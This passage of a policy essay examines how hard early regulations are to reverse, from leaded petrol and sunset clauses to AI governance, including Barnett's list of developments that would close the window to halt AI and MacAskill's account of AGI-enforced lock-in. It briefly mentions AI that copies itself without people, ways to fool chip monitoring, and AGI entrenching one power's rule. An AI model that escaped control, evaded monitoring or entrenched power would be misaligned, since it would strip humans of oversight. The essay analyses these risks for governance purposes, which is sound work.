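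The US government let its study of the lead additive in petrol lapse, and for the next forty years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on it. By the mid-1930s, at least 70 percent of American petrol contained lead.

Five of the signs would have given the right warning in 1925:

- **Accumulating harm.** The surgeon general already knew that lead was a cumulative poison, and high levels remain in soils today.
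- **A growing installed base.** Leaded petrol spread about as Henderson feared.
- **No revision procedure.** The committee asked for more research, but nobody set a date or provided the money.
- **A partial fix.** Ethyl agreed to a limit on the amount of lead per gallon, which spared the government from regulating. Lead then almost vanished as a public health issue for 35 years.
- **No independent evidence.** The leading authority was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry funded. He found lead in farmers in a remote Mexican village and took this as evidence that such levels were natural. Genus and Stirling use the term "Kehoe problem" for a field that a few experts dominate.

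The other three signs would have wrongly suggested that lead would be easy to abandon. Substitutes existed. Midgley himself had driven a car on a blend with 30 percent alcohol in 1921, and government tests in 1933 found that 20 percent blends performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol. But alcohol cost more, and dealers who sold alcohol blends could not get Ethyl's additive. There were also few veto players, and a state or country could ban leaded petrol without waiting for others, as New York did.

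None of the signs on the list covers a company that profits from a choice and also controls the evidence about it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the growth of such interests central to the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Adding this sign would be sensible, but leaded petrol could then no longer be used to test it.

The American phase-out began in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were adding to control other pollutants. No one could have predicted from the list that a separate problem would help. Independent evidence then strengthened the case for the phase-out. Sutton recounts how Herbert Needleman, who later co-wrote the history with Gee, measured lead in thousands of children's milk teeth. From 1979 he reported that the more exposed children had IQ scores four points lower on average. The industry asked Congress to abandon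 or delay its plans.

Children's blood lead fell quickly once lead came out of petrol, but most of the harm to children already exposed was permanent. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) counted 117 countries still using leaded petrol in 2002. Algeria was the last to stop selling it for cars, in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Henderson's window was therefore partly real, because governments could still ban the fuel fifty years later but couldn't undo the harm already done.

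Small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, plans to end this by 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. The signs of lock-in are more useful in this case. Ryan (2026) reports in *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* that each aircraft will need at least a new fuel label, revised operating information and a logbook entry. None of the three companies developing unleaded fuels supports mixing its fuel with a rival's. The law also requires airports to keep supplying leaded fuel until a substitute suits every aircraft that needs it, according to the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). Walsh (2026) reports in *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* that one San Diego airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years while also offering an unleaded one.

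### Rules that expire and rules that come up for review

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. If nobody is paying attention, such a law lapses even when people need it, whereas an ordinary law stays in force even when it is useless.

In the earlier example, a restriction costs 10 in each period and the technology has a 15 percent chance of causing permanent damage worth 100. Suppose the restriction has a sunset clause, legislators always let it lapse if the technology is harmless, and a lapse causes the full damage if the technology is harmful. The expected cost of acting now is then 25 minus 13.5 times the chance that legislators renew a needed restriction. Waiting has an expected cost of 15, so acting now is better only if that chance is above about 74 percent. An ordinary restriction with a 20 percent chance of repeal has an expected cost of 18.3, so a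 sunset clause improves on it if legislators would renew a needed restriction at least half the time.

Colorado passed a general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states followed. Legislatures renewed most of the agencies, and several states later stopped doing sunset reviews.

A scheduled review avoids an accidental lapse, provided that the review happens. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched for American programmes that commit in advance to rethinking a rule from scratch and also gather new evidence for that purpose, a combination they call planned adaptation. Only five of the 32 reported initiatives they examined qualified, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and human and animal nutrition.

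More than half of the 32 failed an earlier check because McCray and colleagues couldn't confirm that anyone had carried them out or that they had led to substantive changes. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies changed rules without studying their effects, or studied the effects but didn't change the rules. The sample was informal, so five in 32 isn't a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that promising to review a rule achieves little by itself.

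The air pollution programme shows that reviews can change standards substantially. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six pollutants every five years. The agency often ran late, and it began several reviews only after people sued, but it reviewed all six and changed many of the standards. Congress also paid for extra research on airborne particles. The agency had first regulated visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres and later those under 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness.

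In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided on the rule. McCray and colleagues add that nobody has much reason to pay for research that might overturn a decision everyone treats as final. American policy on leaded petrol after 1926 fits that description. Even regular reviews can miss things. The Montreal Protocol has them, yet governments kept its feedstock exemption for decades after the assumptions behind it had stopped being true.

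A rule that is easy to tighten is usually easy to loosen too. The EPA relaxed its standards after some of its reviews. Seto and colleagues report that some American states, including Nevada, withdrew support for solar power or electric cars, which led companies and households to undo their investments. McCray and colleagues suspect that many companies would rather have a poor rule than a changing one, and that public-interest groups fear having to fight richer opponents over the same rule repeatedly.

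One answer is to let regulators tighten a rule quickly but require more evidence or more votes to loosen it. That makes sense for a pollutant like CFCs, because nobody can take back what escapes after a rule is loosened by mistake. For E. coli K-12, it would have kept harmless experiments in high-security laboratories for longer. But regulators have to choose the procedure early, and in 1976 they didn't yet know whether the K-12 experiments were harmless.

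## AI governance: which choices look hard to reverse

People who claim there is a critical window for governing artificial intelligence rarely say when it will close. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments in Geneva that theirs might be the last generation able to set the terms on which people and machines coexist. He said the door is still open, but "it will not stay open long" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

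At a summit in Barbados in November, Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A story from the UN's news service, carried as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), quotes a milder request, that they "begin discussions" on one. Governments could begin discussions next week, but finishing a framework is harder. They took 30 months to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol, which dealt with a few gases, whereas Guterres wants shared safety measures, common tests and outside evaluation of the most advanced models. If November 2027 passes without a framework, that won't show whether the window was real, because he never said it would close then.

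Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the same summit that "the horse has already bolted from the stables". But she also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" for the AI models it buys, so she evidently thought some choices remained. Chargaff's letter about bacteria had the same tension.

Other claims are even vaguer. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas wrote in a 2025 book that "we may not have many future chances" to get AI governance right. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) quotes this line and asks who "we" are. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), an essay on African policy, assumes that the rules governments set today will shape AI for decades. They may, but Freitas-Groff's study of referendums suggests that a rule's chance of lasting depends a lot on how many people keep arguing about it.

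The opposite window claim is that regulating AI now would mean losing the AI race for good. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. US vice president JD Vance warned in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, but the ban did not become law.

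Abiri replies that leads in AI don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Believers in the race could answer that a small gap makes every month count, but if followers catch up that fast, a country that fell behind presumably could too, so the loss would not be permanent. Europe's experience with GM crops suggests a narrower worry, that laboratories move away and don't come back.

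### Fifteen ways to lose the option

The most detailed current claim that a policy window is closing comes from Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still do so if they decided to, and lists fifteen developments that would make it harder. He doesn't try to prove that they should.

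His argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, and may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. Once the weights exist, a few chips can run the model. It's therefore far easier to stop people from making a dangerous model than from using one.

Barnett's plan has governments ban training runs above a set amount of computation. To enforce the ban, they would move AI chips, except those in small clusters, into monitored data centres, track new chips as they leave the factory, and inspect one another's sites. They would also restrict research that lets people train powerful models with less computation or on chips spread across many locations. People could keep using today's models.

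He rates how hard it would be to undo each of the fifteen developments:

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or big gains from running models for longer; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can survive and copy itself without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a more divided world |
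| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The ratings are the judgement of one researcher, Barnett, and follow no scoring rule. He also rates each development separately, which can mislead because a reversible choice can have consequences that are hard to reverse. For example, he calls a government's refusal to admit inspectors reversible, since the government can change its mind a year later. But he also thinks refusal could lead directly to someone creating a catastrophically dangerous model, which he considers almost impossible to reverse.

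**Efficient training** determines how fast much of the rest happens. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally able models with less computation, and Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, one chip would be enough to train an equally able model about ten and a half years from now at the slow rate, or less than three years from now at the fast rate. (Both figures assume the same type of chip and the same training time, so better chips would shorten the wait.) No government can monitor every computer with one good chip in it, and published training methods can't be made secret again.

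That is a wide range for a deadline. The trend might also not continue, because some improvements come from very large experiments, which the ban would stop.

**Chips** are harder to judge, and Barnett isn't quite consistent about them. His table rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but his text says that wide proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". Most of the world's AI computing power is in a modest number of large data centres, which makes chips easier to track. But smuggled chips leave no records, governments might hoard chips before a ban, and militaries won't want inspectors in their data centres. He adds that the number of untracked chips matters more than their share. If 5 percent of chips stay untracked while the world's total grows tenfold, the untracked stock also grows tenfold.

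Unlike CFC-12, chips wear out fairly soon, but waiting for them to wear out works only if the research slows down as well. Suppose that 15 percent of the untracked chips fail each year and nobody replaces them. After ten years, only a fifth are left. Even at the slow rate of progress, though, each surviving chip could then train a model of a given ability that takes about 59,000 chips to train today. The smaller stock would be nearly 12,000 times as useful as today's full stock for training the model that governments wanted to prevent.

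**Copied weights** are the clearest case. The weights of the leading freely downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves more along the way. A company that deleted a dangerous model could not prove it to a suspicious rival, because nobody knows how to verify that no copy survives. The Geneva negotiators of 1958 had a similar problem with secret nuclear tests, although a test at least produces seismic waves. Because a copy of the model might survive, governments would have to watch everyone with enough chips to run it, which may be a very large number of people.

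### How good is the claim?

Barnett says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should act early. This makes the claim as a whole untestable. CFC manufacturers could argue for delay by asking for three more years of research every three years, and advocates of early action can likewise warn every year that the point of no return may be just ahead. Parts of the claim can be tested, though, by checking how concentrated the chips are, how fast training gets cheaper, and whether anyone has found a way to verify deletion.

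Barnett's definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" model raises another problem, because it includes models that could help develop a more dangerous successor and models that somebody could modify to do so. He assumes that today's models don't qualify. If a model already on thousands of hard drives does qualify, then by his own account much of the window closed before he published.

The window would also close on only part of AI governance. Barnett says his measures matter less to governments that are content with the weaker assurance provided by rules on legal liability or company reporting. For example, a court could still fine a company even if governments had lost track of chips.

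His immediate proposals are modest, and the result of Arrow, Fisher and Henry supports most of them. He wants governments to track chips, fund research on monitoring them, require companies to report what their models can do, and keep talking to China. A government can drop any of these policies if the danger turns out to be small. The exception is his advice to keep chip-making equipment away from countries that might not accept inspections. Countries cut off from the equipment have a reason to build their own, and if they succeed, chip production will be less concentrated and no later government will be able to undo that.

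### The case for waiting

Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that AI safety campaigners tried to do too much with their first political opening, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They wanted rules for dangers that mostly didn't exist yet. Such rules are easy to oppose because they impose paperwork immediately but bring no noticeable benefit for years. The campaigners hedged their warnings, but short meetings and news stories didn't convey the caveats. Some politicians came away with an exaggerated fear of AI-designed germs, and when tests suggested that the models of the time gave limited help, the campaigners lost credibility.

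Leicht thinks defeat also set campaigners back. California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, failed in 2024 and left behind a coalition of opponents who now know one another and know which arguments work. This is the reverse of what Freitas-Groff found for most ballot measures, where the losing side gradually disengages. Leicht thinks campaigners should have concentrated on building expert bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which attract less opposition and have credibility they can use at the next opportunity. He concedes that his argument is weaker if dangers arrive suddenly, with no smaller disasters first.

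Events over the next two years supported part of this, as political attention did return. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But the institutes were less sheltered from politics than Leicht hoped. Chesterman recounts that by 2025 the British and American institutes had changed their names, and the international summit that began in 2023 with a focus on AI safety had become one on "AI action", which many attendees compared to a trade show.

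Renewed attention doesn't guarantee a decision either. Researchers at Chatham House, a London policy institute, think that only a serious disruption is likely to break the deadlock over global AI rules, and they compared what followed three earlier crises. After the 2008 crash, governments overhauled bank regulation, largely because central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to do it. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, changed how Britain handles such attacks but produced few international rules. Covid-19 killed at least seven million people, and governments still haven't built a strong international system for the next pandemic. So another opening will probably come, but it may take a disaster, and governments could easily waste it. The three crises were chosen as contrasts, so they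 can't show how often governments waste such openings.

Lawmakers who act early also risk regulating the wrong thing. Chesterman's example is an American computer-crime law of 1984. Read literally, it meant people could be jailed for sharing a password with a spouse. The Supreme Court did not narrow the law until 2021.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 is a more complicated example. Congress passed it when phone calls, television and data were turning into the same digital signals. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) praises Congress for not trying to predict the technology. The Act targeted bottlenecks, such as a phone company's control of the line into each house, and told an expert agency to work out the details. The agency made more than a hundred rules and other decisions to carry it out. The essay recommends the same approach for AI, first requiring the companies that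 control chips, cloud computing and leading models to give rivals fair access, and then letting an agency handle safety and adapt its rules as the technology changes.

But according to the same essay, "scale won". Congress wanted phone and cable companies to compete with one another, but over the next thirty years they merged. The old AT&T, which an antitrust case had broken up, largely reassembled itself. The Act also left out the new internet companies that came to matter most. The law's flexibility kept Congress from locking in the wrong technology, but it didn't produce the competition Congress wanted. This is a reason to write AI laws that officials can amend, but not much of a reason to write them later, since the companies had more power to resist once they had merged.

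### Model weights and technical standards

A company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it quickly. If it publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies, just as nobody could recall encryption software in the 1990s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that things without a physical form are far harder to control. Effective controls tend to focus on physical objects, which favours controlling chips rather than weights.

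Published weights can persist without doing harm, though. K-12 bacteria multiplied in a dish but died out elsewhere, and an old model on a hard drive does nothing until someone runs it. Most published models fall out of use within a year or two as better ones appear. Whether the worst use of the weights stays dangerous depends on defences. Software companies can fix the flaws that a model can exploit, but a model that helps people make a disease is worse, because vaccines take longer than software updates. The decision to publish is therefore the most lopsided choice on the list, since a company that delays can publish next year if the fear was groundless, but one that publishes too soon can't recall the weights.

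AI technical standards look much easier to change than internet addresses were. Many AI systems connect to outside programs, such as calendars and databases, through the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The first version had no standard way to check who was allowed to connect, but a March 2025 revision added one. In these early versions, the two programs agreed on which version to use when they connected, so the standard could change without everyone switching on the same day. A handful of companies make most of the AI systems that use the protocol, and they can push updates, as browser makers did with HTTPS. The warning sign of lock-in would be many neglected devices and business systems that still need an old, insecure version.

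### Laws, promises and agreements

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the first good test of whether an early AI law locks in. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, depending on the system. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first date, moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people.

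The European Commission had proposed the change only eight months earlier. The same institutions spent almost three years on their gene-editing law, so the number of veto players can't explain the difference. The approaching deadline was probably the reason. Companies would soon have duties whose detailed technical standards weren't ready, and doing nothing had become the worse option for most governments. A postponement is also the easiest revision to agree on, because nobody has to say what a better rule would be. The duties had never applied, so the EU loosened them without learning whether they worked.

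Early AI laws look fairly easy to weaken, at least when large companies want them weakened. It is unknown whether governments could tighten one as fast. It is also unclear what will happen to the high-risk duties once companies have spent money complying, since those companies may then want their competitors to have to comply too.

Company promises are even easier to reverse. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, a decision that critics cited in a public statement that November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The commitment had lasted about two and a half years, slightly less than the nuclear test moratorium of 1958. Anthropic needed nobody else's consent to end it, and a promise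 to stop regardless of what rivals do becomes harder to keep as they get closer.

In September 2026 President Trump brought together several technology executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Companies can presumably abandon most of it without a vote in Congress. Self-regulation therefore carries the least risk of leaving people stuck with bad rules, but it is also the weakest kind of rule in a crisis.

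International agreements have the opposite problem, because there is little to reverse. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred were party to none. If governments do write the framework Guterres wants, the rule for changing it will matter as much as the contents. A clause like the Montreal Protocol's would let a large majority tighten the limits for everyone, while one like the 1996 test ban treaty's could keep the framework from entering into force for decades. America and China would want a veto over anything that affected their companies. An agreement that gave them one might still be worth having, but they would probably keep the veto, as the three original parties to the 1963 treaty did.

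### Could AI make its own rules last?

The historical cases may mislead because they involved only humans. Officials retired, scientists changed their minds, and governments fell. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially any mental work a person can, would let people build institutions that don't change in these ways. The philosopher William MacAskill retells and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

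Suppose that one country or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It could do the following:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Build police and military machines that obey the constitution and refer disputes to that AGI.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no single disaster destroys them all.
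4. Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions, which go on learning, still have the same goals.

The last step has no human equivalent. MacAskill compares it to American judges being able to summon James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the Constitution meant. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way if each could inspect the other's machines well enough to know what they would enforce.

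MacAskill adds other ways change might stop. Leaders might live indefinitely, through better medicine or because a computer can run a copy of their mind. Most new minds may be AI systems whose designers choose their values. People might also learn to edit their own beliefs and make themselves unable to doubt a religion or a party.

Looking for people who want to leave and can't works as a test for lock-in in the older cases. It would miss lock-in in a dictatorship that designed its citizens to approve of it, because nobody would want to leave. MacAskill rejects defining lock-in this way because it excludes rulers who could change their society but never will, which he considers one of the central cases. He asks instead whether an event greatly narrows the range of likely futures.

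The rulers wouldn't need permanent control at the start. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a short period of entrenched power gives the rulers time to arrange a longer one. A hypothetical regime with a 10 percent chance of falling in every decade has about a 35 percent chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 38,000 of lasting a thousand years. A regime that faces the same risk in its first decade, but uses each decade to halve the risk in the next, has about an 81 percent chance of never falling.

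One objection to lock-in claims is that history has been in constant flux, and almost nothing has lasted. MacAskill answers that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, yet the ball always ends up in a slot. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but not that change is about to stop. A wheel stops because of friction, and whether AGI would have a similar effect on human affairs is still disputed. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-run future will be, but that is a personal estimate.

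The scheme also requires developers to give an AI system exactly the goals they intend, which they can't yet do reliably. The treaty version would require them to read a system's goals from its weights, which they can't do yet either. Saved copies protect a constitution from gradual drift, but they don't settle what it means in situations its writers never imagined. The AGI would have to decide, and its decision might depend on accidents of its training. These obstacles are only partly reassuring, because a regime could lock in something that even its founders didn't want.

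In his 2022 book review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that MacAskill uses the term "value lock-in" for different things. At least two are worth separating: one power might conquer the rest and forbid change, or many competitors might converge on whatever values help them compete. A rule against concentrating power could help with the first but would do little about the second.

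AI could also help with correction. Chesterman notes that Maas surveys ways to use AI to monitor arms control, human rights and environmental law. Cheaper monitoring might have produced a better test ban in 1963, although it wouldn't have made Khrushchev more willing to accept inspections.

The older cases can't settle whether AGI would make institutions permanent, but they do suggest looking at what keeps a law in place. A determined group can reopen a law that lasts only through inattention, but a law that machines enforce everywhere, all the time, would not have that weakness. Legislators should therefore decide how people can change such a law before machines start enforcing it. They could, for example, give an AI system authority that lapses after five years unless they vote to renew it, though this protects them only if the system actually stops when its authority lapses.

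### Less time to correct mistakes

Even if no choice is permanently locked in, rapid progress in AI could make the historical record too optimistic a guide. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that in June 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that the technology was outpacing "governments' ability to adapt". For example, if a law bans training above a fixed amount of computation, people can build equally able models below the limit as training gets more efficient. The table uses the range Barnett cites for these efficiency gains, 3 to 60 times a year, to show how outdated the limit would become if revising it took as long as some familiar decisions.

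| Decision | Time taken | Fall in the computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing the EU's high-risk duties | 8 months | 2 to 15 times |
| Guterres's deadline for a framework | 1 year | 3 to 60 times |
| First major revision of the NIH Guidelines | 2½ years | 16 to 28,000 times |
| Montreal Protocol, from a 50 percent cut to a phase-out | 3 years | 27 to 216,000 times |

The largest figures extend an extreme estimate over years and probably shouldn't be taken seriously. But even at the slow rate, a limit that took two and a half years to revise, as the NIH Guidelines did, would end up 16 times too high. That was the fastest major revision in the older cases, but it looks slow here. Legislators could write a formula into the law that lowers the limit each year, or let officials adjust it on a schedule. Either would be better than a new vote every time, provided somebody keeps measuring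 how efficient training has become.

Some parts of correcting a mistake do not need more time. It is easy to include a revision procedure at the start, though the first NIH Guidelines lacked one. Software fixes can spread as fast as the software itself, as Chrome's updates show. Common problems should also be found sooner. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two, so a fault that affects one user in a million would now affect about a thousand people within two years of launch.

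Faster rollout does not reveal slow harms sooner. If a chatbot affects how a child learns to read or make friends, researchers still have to wait for the child to grow up. To study lead's effect on children, Needleman needed thousands of milk teeth and the IQ scores of the children who had lost them. A faster rollout of leaded petrol would only have exposed more children before he had his results.
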